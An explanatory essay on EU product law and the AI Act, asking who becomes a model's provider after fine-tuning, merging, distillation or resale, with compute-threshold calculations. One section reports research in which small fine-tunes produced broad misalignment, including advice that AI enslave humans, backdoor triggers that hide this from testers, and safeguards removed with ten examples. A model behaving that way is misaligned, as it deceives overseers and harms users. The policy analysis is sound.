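# Who counts as the manufacturer when AI models are fine-tuned, merged, resold or redistributed

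## Roles in product law and how AI models are changed and passed on

In European Union product law, the manufacturer is the person or company that makes a product, or has someone else make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's compliance with the safety rules. Importers, distributors and other businesses in the supply chain have lighter duties, mostly checking that the manufacturer met its obligations. These rules developed around physical goods such as lifts, toys and pressure vessels, where one company usually makes the product and the others only pass it on.

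AI models often change between the original developer and the final user. A model consists of a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights), which a developer has fixed by training on data, and a design for computing with them. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, copy it, train it further, combine it with another model, rename it or charge for access to it, and the next person can do the same to the result. By the time a hospital or a bank uses the model, half a dozen companies may have modified or distributed it. Which of them counts as the manufacturer largely determines who must test the product, keep its documents and withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, and also affects who pays compensation when someone gets hurt.

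### One responsible maker

Most EU product laws share definitions that the EU adopted in 2008 in Decision No 768/2008/EC, part of a package called the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) gives the fullest official account of them. The guide is not binding, and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in November 2025 that it had not been updated for a number of years. It also predates the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The guide is still the sensible place to start because the AI Act builds on the same framework.

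Product law concentrates responsibility in one company because whoever carries out the conformity assessment must know how the product works inside. This assessment is the procedure for showing, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer must therefore understand the design and construction, even if subcontractors did the work, and it cannot pass its responsibility on to a subcontractor, a distributor or a user. Otherwise, each company in a long chain could say that another was responsible, and an authority might find that none of them had the complete file on the product.

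The manufacturer's main duty is that assessment. It must also draw up the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking where the law requires it, keep the documents, usually for ten years, and correct, withdraw or recall a product that fails to comply. These duties are the same for manufacturers inside and outside the EU, according to the European Union's *General product compliance* page for businesses.

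An importer is a business established in the EU that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Its main duty is to make sure beforehand that the manufacturer has done the assessment and drawn up the documents. It adds its own name and address but need not repeat the tests. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available, such as a wholesaler or a shop. Distributors must act with due care. They check for the marking, the instructions and the names of the manufacturer and importer, and they must not supply a product if they know, or as professionals should have assumed, that it is non-compliant.

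An authorised representative is a person in the EU who holds a written mandate from the manufacturer. The representative handles administrative tasks, keeping the declaration and the technical file ready for the authorities and cooperating with them, but the manufacturer cannot delegate the work of making the product comply. If the representative of a non-EU manufacturer starts supplying the product to distributors or consumers, the representative becomes the importer, with the importer's duties.

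End users have no duties under these laws, but a company that builds someone else's product into its own has duties as the manufacturer of the finished product. It may rely on the component's conformity assessment, but a CE marking on every component does not guarantee that the finished product complies.

### How someone else becomes the manufacturer

According to the European Commission, a business that places a product on the market under its own name or trademark automatically becomes its manufacturer. It takes on full responsibility for the conformity assessment, even if someone else carried it out, and must hold all the technical documentation and test reports, though these may bear the original maker's name. A supermarket that sells own-brand kettles can get these documents because it has a contract with the factory and can insist on them. A company that downloads an open-weight model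 and renames it often has only a standard licence and cannot demand the original developer's training records.

The other way is to change the product so much that the law treats it as a new one, which lawyers call substantial modification. Under the 2022 guide, a product that someone has changed after it went into service counts as new if:

1. the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
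2. the change brings a different kind of hazard or a higher risk, judged by what the applicable EU law is meant to protect against; and
3. someone makes the product available again (or puts it into service, where the law in question covers that).

All three conditions must hold. For software, the Commission replaces "purpose" with "intended functions" and requires that the changed hazard or higher risk result from the update. Updates that cannot affect compliance count as maintenance, as does replacing a worn part with a slightly better one.

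Whoever changes a product must judge whether the change makes them its manufacturer. If it does, they must have a full conformity assessment done and put their own name and address on the product. They don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, but they must show that those aspects are unaffected.

Other passages in the guide set a lower threshold. A modified product sold under a name other than the original manufacturer's should count as new "in any case". An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer once it modifies a product to the extent that compliance "may be affected", with no mention of increased risk. The mismatch may matter less for AI models than it first appears, because people who modify a model usually rename it too, and under the general rules the name can determine who the manufacturer is without applying the three criteria.

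Individual laws then add their own definitions. *The Download* (2024), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, complains that the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation, the General Product Safety Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act all use the term "substantial modification" but define it inconsistently. The association's members would like fewer rules to reconcile, but the complaint is accurate enough that a conclusion reached under one of these laws should not be applied to another without checking. The Product Liability Directive also has its own definition of a manufacturer.

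The common framework is under revision. According to a follow-up document published by the European Parliament (2026), the Commission is examining how the definitions can be adapted to digital product information and circular-economy practices, among other things. *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, from the German occupational safety and standardisation body KAN, gave the end of the third quarter of 2026 as the planned date for a proposal, under the name European Product Act. The definitions would change only after the Parliament and the Council vote to adopt it.

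### When the duties begin

"Placing on the market" means making a product available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity. A manufacturer or importer places an item on the market when it first supplies it to a distributor or user. Later supplies, from wholesaler to shop and from shop to customer, are only making available. The distinction matters because a product must meet the requirements in force on the day it is placed on the market.

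A supply in this sense requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. It does not require payment or a physical handover, so a gift or loan counts. The European Commission excludes intellectual property rights from these rights. A copyright licence alone would therefore presumably not be enough, whereas a download gives the user a copy to keep. The Commission also applies the concept to each individual item, not to a product type. That works for goods with serial numbers but fits badly with a file, because every download creates a new copy.

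For online offers, the test is whether the seller targets users in the EU. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. Delivery to the EU, payment by EU customers and use of EU languages all count towards targeting. A free English-language download page run from California shows few of these signs, even if thousands of Europeans use it, so whether it targets the EU could be arguable under the general rules.

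Putting into service is the first use of a product in the EU, by the end user, for its intended purpose (the use its maker specifies). Some laws, including those on machinery and medical devices, also attach duties to this moment. This matters for organisations that build a tool but never sell it. Making a product for one's own use does not normally count as placing it on the market, but where the law covers putting into service, whoever puts the product into service has the same responsibilities as a manufacturer who sells one.

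Commercial activity is the vaguest of these terms. The Commission explains it as providing goods in a business-related context, judged case by case on how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends. A supply can be commercial even if it is free or comes from a non-profit organisation, but occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities normally don't count. Much open-source software falls between these cases, because a company pays the staff and gives the code away since it earns money on something else. DIGITALEUROPE argues that the Cyber Resilience Act's use of the term fails to capture such business models. A hobbyist who uploads one merged model is probably not engaged in commercial activity, but it is harder to say for one who uploads a new model every week and advertises a consultancy on the same page.

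### The AI Act's names for the roles

The AI Act has the same basic cast, with a new name for the manufacturer and a new role for professional users.

| General product law | AI Act | What is different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Provider | Develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark; for a system, putting it into service also counts |
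| Authorised representative | Authorised representative | Holds its mandate from the provider |
| Importer | Importer | AI systems only, and only those bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU |
| Distributor | Distributor | AI systems only |
| End user, without duties | Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting, and does have duties |

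A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Large language models are the usual example. The Act defines importers and distributors of AI systems but not of models, so a company that passes on a model on its own, unchanged, fits neither definition.

The distinction between a model and a system therefore determines which set of roles is available, and the Act does not draw it sharply. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models, and the definitions of models often relied on those of systems. For current neural networks, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system is the model plus further components, including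 an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a file of weights on a website is a model, while a chatbot or a program that analyses X-rays and prints a report is a system.

Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the difference between a model and the system built on it. In a Chinese criminal case over a companion app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court attributed the fault to the system's makers rather than to the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures. But the personal data at issue may already have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the system could not reach it.

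### What downstream parties do to a model

A downstream modifier is a party that changes a general-purpose model someone else has released. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks common modification techniques by how deeply they customise the model, from least (writing prompts) to most (distillation).

Prompting does not change the model. The company writes standing instructions, such as "answer as an insurance adviser", which the model receives with each user's question. Adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, involves roughly the same degree of intervention.

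Retrieval also does not change the weights. Software searches the company's own documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model answers from material that was not in its training data. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, both prompting and retrieval change the system but not the model.

Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a company trains on its own data while the original weights stay frozen. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the company adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, under 1% as many. The company can publish the adapter as a small separate file, or add it to the original weights and publish the complete result, which looks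 like a new model but behaves the same as the original with the adapter loaded.

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training and may change every parameter. It can use new worked examples, or it can use new ratings from people or another AI to reward preferred answers. It produces a complete set of weights as large as the original. Hacker and Holweg rank adapters and full fine-tuning at the same level.

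Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. A common method starts with a base model θ₀ and two models fine-tuned from it, θ₁ and θ₂, and computes θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀), where a and b set how much of each model's fine-tuning to keep. The models need the same architecture and usually a common ancestor. Merging requires no training data and can take only minutes on an ordinary computer. The merged model may have abilities from both fine-tuned models, as well as faults that neither had.

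Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student may share no parameters with the teacher and may have a different architecture, so it is doubtful whether "modification" is the right word. A company with access to the teacher's outputs can do this without having the teacher's weights.

Other operations are meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Copying produces an identical file. Compression makes the file smaller, most often by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. This changes nearly every stored number. Ideally the model's answers stay close to the original's, but how close is unknown without testing. A company can also resell access to a model through an application programming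 interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. The customer never receives the weights and may not know whose they are.

The technical ranking is a poor guide to legal effect. Merging can change a model's behaviour a great deal with almost no computation, but the AI Act's main test for a modified general-purpose model is a threshold of training compute. Light changes can also do harm. In one of Hacker and Holweg's cases, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and puts workers in danger. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that sends job applications to a general-purpose system through an API, using a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company changes none of the model's parameters, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system because it has given the system a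 new purpose in recruitment.

Schnurr also points out that general-purpose systems generally have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose. This makes the Blue Guide's criteria hard to apply, because they compare the changed product with an assessed original. A lab that offers its model for almost any use, and invites people to fine-tune it, could argue that it foresaw nearly every change, in which case the first criterion would hardly ever be met. But it seems about as defensible on the wording to say that the lab assessed no specific use and so foresaw none of the changes.

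### A chain from lab to hospital

The following chain is invented, but each of its links is ordinary.

| Party | What it does | What happens to the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A, in the US | Trains and releases an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters | A creates them |
| Platform B | Hosts A's model for download | Nothing |
| Company C, in the EU | Fine-tunes A's model on clinical text and republishes it | C changes them by training |
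| Developer D | Merges C's model with another | D changes them by arithmetic |
| Reseller E | Sells API access to C's model under E's own brand | Nothing |
| Firm F | Builds a triage assistant on E's API | Nothing; F never receives them |
| Hospital G | Uses the assistant to help decide which patients to see first | Nothing |

Lab A trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so Lab A's training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. C's clinical fine-tuning would normally use a tiny fraction of that, and D's merge would use almost no compute.

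A nurse at G who gets a wrong priority score sees F's product on the screen. F bought an E-branded service and may never have heard of C, whose clinical training could have caused the error. C knows its own data well but knows very little about A's. Nothing that F or G uses depends on D's merged model, but other people can download that model and start new chains from it.

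## When fine-tuning or merging makes someone the provider of a general-purpose model

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a distributor, importer or deployer that changes someone else's AI system can become a provider, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The Act has no equivalent rule for companies that change someone else's model. It therefore doesn't settle whether Company C, in the chain above, became a provider when it fine-tuned Lab A's open-weight model on clinical text and published the result.

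Two recitals touch on the question. Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The legislators wrote in recital 97 that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". In recital 109 they wrote that, after a modification, the provider's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by adding details of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. They didn't specify how large the change must be, or whether these obligations fall on the original developer or on whoever made the change.

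Hacker and Holweg see two ways to read the Act. Either it doesn't regulate people who fine-tune general-purpose models unless they put the result to a high-risk use, or recital 109 extends provider duties to at least some of them. Hacker and Holweg think the second reading is much stronger. The original developer usually doesn't know about the fine-tuning, so it makes little sense to give the developer duties limited to that fine-tuning. They also describe a company that fine-tunes one of the most advanced models on posts from the message board 4chan, producing a chatbot that spreads hate. The original lab did not do this, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system, so if the company isn't a provider either, nobody has to assess or reduce the new risk.

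They reach that result by applying Article 25 by analogy, which is a weak basis for a fine. The Act's definition of a provider may be a more direct route, since it covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name. If a fine-tuned model can be a new model, as recital 97 allows, then whoever fine-tuned it has developed one, and no analogy is necessary. The dispute is then about how much change makes a new model.

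### The one-third line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to that group. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of significant change, so a modifier counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

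The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do bind the Commission in practice, since it has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "an indicative criterion" and require each case to be assessed individually, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the specific circumstance in which modifiers become providers. The Commission therefore probably won't treat a modifier well below the threshold as a provider, but this is not certain, and a court could take a different view.

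The European Commission accepts 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule of thumb used to calculate Lab A's training compute. This rule gives the following figures for A and C.

| Activity | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of A's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | All |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | One third |
| C's clinical fine-tuning | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | One hundred-thousandth |

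C would have to train on more than 33,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning the whole model and training it originally both involve 8 billion parameters, so the parameter count cancels out and the threshold is a third of the number of tokens the original developer used. Training an adapter instead saves only perhaps a third of the compute, because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

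Companies can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the average utilisation. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission's worked example uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those values, C's fine-tuning would take one chip about four hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 135,000 chip-hours, or just under six days on 1,000 chips. A large company could pay for that, but it would have more trouble finding 5 trillion tokens of new text worth training on.

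A compute estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and the modifier should record its method and assumptions. This matters only to modifiers near the threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because companies may use more compute to modify models in the future.

Crossing the line has consequences only if the modified model is itself a general-purpose model. The indicator is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A's model has about seven times that much compute. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, no matter how much compute was used to train it. A modifier that trains a model so heavily on one task that the model loses its other abilities could therefore escape these duties, despite having drastically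 changed the model's generality.

The modifier must also place the model on the market, which can happen without a sale or a download. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that retrained a model on a huge scale and used it only in its own lending department could meet this condition.

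### When the original compute is unknown

People who modify open-weight models can usually estimate the original compute, because the file shows the parameter count and developers often publish the number of training tokens. This is harder for closed models. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

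These replacements can be far stricter than the ordinary test. In the table below, the two larger models are invented.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this | Fallback line | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A's model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 times |
| A large model without systemic risk | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 90 times |
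| A model with systemic risk | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 50 times |

If A had kept its token count secret and C couldn't estimate it, C's threshold would fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion. The modifier would face a stricter threshold because the original developer withheld information, which seems unfair. The modifier also has to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model, since the two fallback thresholds differ by a factor of 100. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model on the vendor's computers may know neither the parameter count nor the hardware time, and so can't calculate how much compute its own fine-tuning used either.

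None of this changes the outcome for most fine-tuning. C would still be about 4,600 times below the lower fallback line. It matters more to a company that continues training a large model on hundreds of billions of tokens, which would benefit from getting the original compute figure in writing.

### What a new provider owes

A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model takes on the duties in Article 53 of the Act, but only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary must cover the data it used. It does not have to reconstruct the original developer's files.

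| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build systems on the model | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
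| Appoint an authorised representative, if outside the EU | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

Many "open" models don't meet the conditions of the open-source exemption. Anyone must be able to use, change and redistribute the model, the weights and architecture must be public, and the provider must not charge for access. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Hosting the model only on an ad-funded website counts as charging. If C had become a provider and met all these conditions, it would need only the copyright policy and a summary of its 150 million tokens of clinical text.

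A modifier who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, so the systemic-risk classification carries over. The modifier can dispute this when notifying the Commission, but the duties apply in the meantime. They also cover the whole model. Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification without distinguishing between types of model, but the Commission spells out that limit only for the documentation and copyright duties. It is hard to see how the limit could work for the safety duties, since nobody can test a set of changed weights for dangerous abilities without running the complete model.

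These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering a recall and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), did not postpone these powers.

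The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reported that more than thirty providers received requests, some about safety and some about copyright and transparency. It describes the requests as aimed at companies that develop or market a general-purpose model, not at small businesses that build on one. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build systems on other people's models, so a customer's complaint could lead to a dispute over the one-third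 threshold.

The compute threshold has not changed, though it may. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text, and in July 2026 Mayer Brown still gave 10²³ FLOP as the general-purpose threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on press reports of an internal note, lists a review of a compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ figure for systemic risk, the fallback threshold would also rise for those who modify systemic-risk models whose original training compute is unknown.

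### Merging, successive modifiers, distillation and vendor fine-tuning

Developer D merged C's model with another descendant of A's model. A merge using the usual formula takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for 8 billion parameters. That is about one five-trillionth of the threshold. If only D's own arithmetic counts, merging can never make anyone a provider under the compute indicator, whatever the merged model can do.

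The one-third test could arguably also count the training that went into the second parent, since the European Commission includes the training of all merged models when it adds up a model's cumulative compute to see whether it has systemic risk. This would change nothing for two lightly fine-tuned parents. But if the second parent had been trained on another 6 trillion tokens, D would exceed the threshold without having trained anything. The Commission's wording, "training compute used for the modification", better fits the narrower reading, which leaves out that training. D could still become a provider under the general test of significant change, and merging is the clearest case in which that test and the one-third indicator can give different answers.

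A similar gap appears when several parties modify a model in turn. Suppose three unrelated companies each add training worth just under a third of A's original compute. The total compute behind the final model is almost twice A's, yet none of the three is a provider. If each company instead measured its work against the version it received, the allowance would grow at every step and the total could reach nearly 2.4 times A's compute. The guidelines do not settle which version is the "original model" or whether earlier modifications count. Counting them would make the third company a provider because of the first two companies' work, which it may know nothing about. Ignoring them lets a heavily retrained model circulate without anyone being required to document the changes.

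According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's April 2025 draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its training pushed the combined compute over 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved of this rule because it would have stopped companies from splitting development to stay under the systemic-risk threshold. The final text omits it. If a lab trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Only the general test could make that company responsible for the new systemic risk.

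The one-third threshold applies only to parties other than Lab A who aren't acting on A's behalf. If A itself fine-tunes, compresses, merges or distils its model, the European Commission treats the result as part of the same model's life cycle, and A has to keep its documentation up to date.

Whether distillation produces a new model or modifies an existing one depends on where the student model's weights come from. A company that trains a student from scratch on a teacher's outputs has developed its own model. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat it as new even if it behaves very much like the teacher, and they give DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI's models as an example. A company that trains from scratch doesn't need to compare its compute with a third of the teacher's. The company is a provider if the student is a general-purpose model and the company places it on the market.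 But many developers instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model on the teacher's answers. Under the guidelines, that looks like a modification of the open-weight model, and the threshold is a third of that model's compute.

Compute is a particularly poor measure of what a distilled model can do. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the teacher's own training, even in the broader calculation for systemic risk, though that calculation does include the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded answers. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, well below the general-purpose indicator of 10²³ FLOP, but the student may have picked up a broad range of abilities from a much larger teacher. Hacker and Holweg argue that such a student should count as general-purpose unless the evidence shows otherwise.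 The guidelines leave room for this, since a model below the indicator can qualify on its abilities in exceptional cases.

When a company fine-tunes a model through a vendor's API, it uploads examples, and the vendor trains the model on its own computers, keeps the changed weights and gives the company access to its own version. The European Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. That favours treating the vendor as the modifier, since it can inspect the result, test it and switch it off. However, the customer chose the data and may be the only one who knows what is in it. If the vendor counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning is further development of its own model, and the customer doesn't need to check whether it has passed the threshold for becoming a provider. A customer spending enough on fine-tuning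 for the answer to matter shouldn't rely on a footnote.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which compute counts. The model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights towards the better ones. Producing the answers can use much of the compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is debatable whether that includes generating answers that the process later discards. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial phase made up 40% of the total compute used to train OpenAI's o1 model. If an outside company had done that later training, it would have used two thirds as much compute as the initial training, which is twice the Commission's one-third threshold.

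### Small fine-tunes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third line is that small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or the role of AI.

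The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba reached about 5% on the eight selected questions, so 20% is closer to the top of the range than to a typical result.

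The finding is hard to dismiss because the effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly plant security flaws, and to have applied it far outside programming. In another version, the researchers put the flaws only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so someone testing it without knowing the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

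If each example were 500 tokens long and training made one pass through the set, the same experiment on A's 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about one five-millionth of the compute used in the original training and well under a millionth of the one-third threshold.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents in API fees. Fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions also weakened the safeguards, raising the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from roughly one in twenty to almost one in three. So even though C had no bad intentions, it can't assume that its clinical version refuses everything that A's model refused. The models in these experiments are now old, and the size of the effect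 will differ between models, but the results show that low compute doesn't guarantee a small change.

The European Commission could accept all this and still keep its threshold. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it argues that the many actors who might be providers need conditions that are simple to check. A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute will very probably involve significant change and a lot of new data, which justifies the documentation and copyright duties. This is a decent argument for treating everyone above the threshold as a provider, but a much weaker one for exempting everyone below it, where nearly all modifiers fall.

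### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test. A modifier would always have to carry out a "consequence scan", a structured assessment of what could go wrong because of the change. The scan is based on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. If the scan found a major new or increased risk, the modifier would become a provider even if the change used far less compute than the threshold.

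In their examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally leave the company outside the rules. Fine-tuning on hate speech, or on news reports that could lead the model to accuse a named person of a crime, would bring it under them. So would editing a model's weights to disable its refusals, even though this takes negligible compute. The test also covers changes outside the weights. A system that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would stay outside the rules, but one that draws on the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not.

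By the same reasoning, C would probably become a provider. Clinical text can contain patient details that the model might repeat, and errors in medical answers can injure people. D would have to test its merged model to learn anything useful about it, because a merge has no new training data to examine.

This test has the right focus but some practical weaknesses. The modifier does the scan itself and has a strong interest in finding no major risk. Hacker and Holweg would let a company treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, provided the reductions matter most for the intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so two careful people could scan the same model and disagree. And someone who did the scan without testing the model would have flagged the insecure-code data in the experiment above because it might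 produce bad code, but probably wouldn't have predicted advice to enslave humanity.

They also accept that provider status is sometimes the wrong remedy. In their example of the maintenance assistant with an outdated manual, the model could pass an evaluation that checks its answers against the manual, because the fault is in the choice of documents. They would leave that case to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, and apply model rules to retrieval only where the consequences could be catastrophic.

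The same point weakens their proposal for ordinary models more generally. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to follow copyright law, summarise its training data and, unless exempt, write documentation that includes the tests it ran. Article 53 does not require it to reduce the risks it finds. Making C a provider would usefully tell firm F more about C's training data, but it would not oblige C to fix a model that gives dangerous answers. For these models, the Commission's high threshold gives up relatively little safety and saves thousands of small developers from having to judge their own status.

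The case for a risk-based test is strongest for systemic-risk models. Their providers must test them and reduce their risks, and a fine-tune that uses little compute can remove safeguards the original lab needed to meet those duties. With the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, practically nobody who does such a fine-tune will count as a provider. A test limited to these models would also affect far fewer companies, though Hacker and Holweg would apply a risk-based test to all general-purpose models.

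Governments could also place duties on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies for the EU and the UK. The first is to regulate downstream developers directly. They could have to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents, with criteria to limit these duties to the developers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The second is to regulate upstream developers, who could have to strengthen safeguards and limit what customers may modify. The third is to add no new regulation, and instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

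None of the three is sufficient alone. Downstream developers are numerous and scattered, and often know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. Upstream developers can't foresee every change, and strict duties could push them to forbid useful ones. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and binding duties for upstream developers that cover the risks of modification. They also recommend that governments monitor the downstream market and prepare targeted duties for cases where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The Commission's current approach is similar in practice because its duties fall almost entirely on the original developers, but it has no targeted rule ready for a dangerous modification that uses little compute.

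Upstream control works best when the vendor keeps the weights. A vendor that offers fine-tuning through an API can screen the training examples and test the result before the customer gets access. Lab A can do neither after it has published its model. It can put safety terms in its licence, and the European Commission allows this without withdrawing the open-source exemption if the terms are proportionate. But someone who has downloaded the model can still try to remove the safeguards.

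## Passing a model on unchanged through hosting, API resale and rebranding

Platform B and Reseller E do not change the weights. Under general product law they would at least be distributors, but the AI Act has no distributor role for general-purpose models. The European Commission explains in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that the rules on these models "only regulate the 'provider'".

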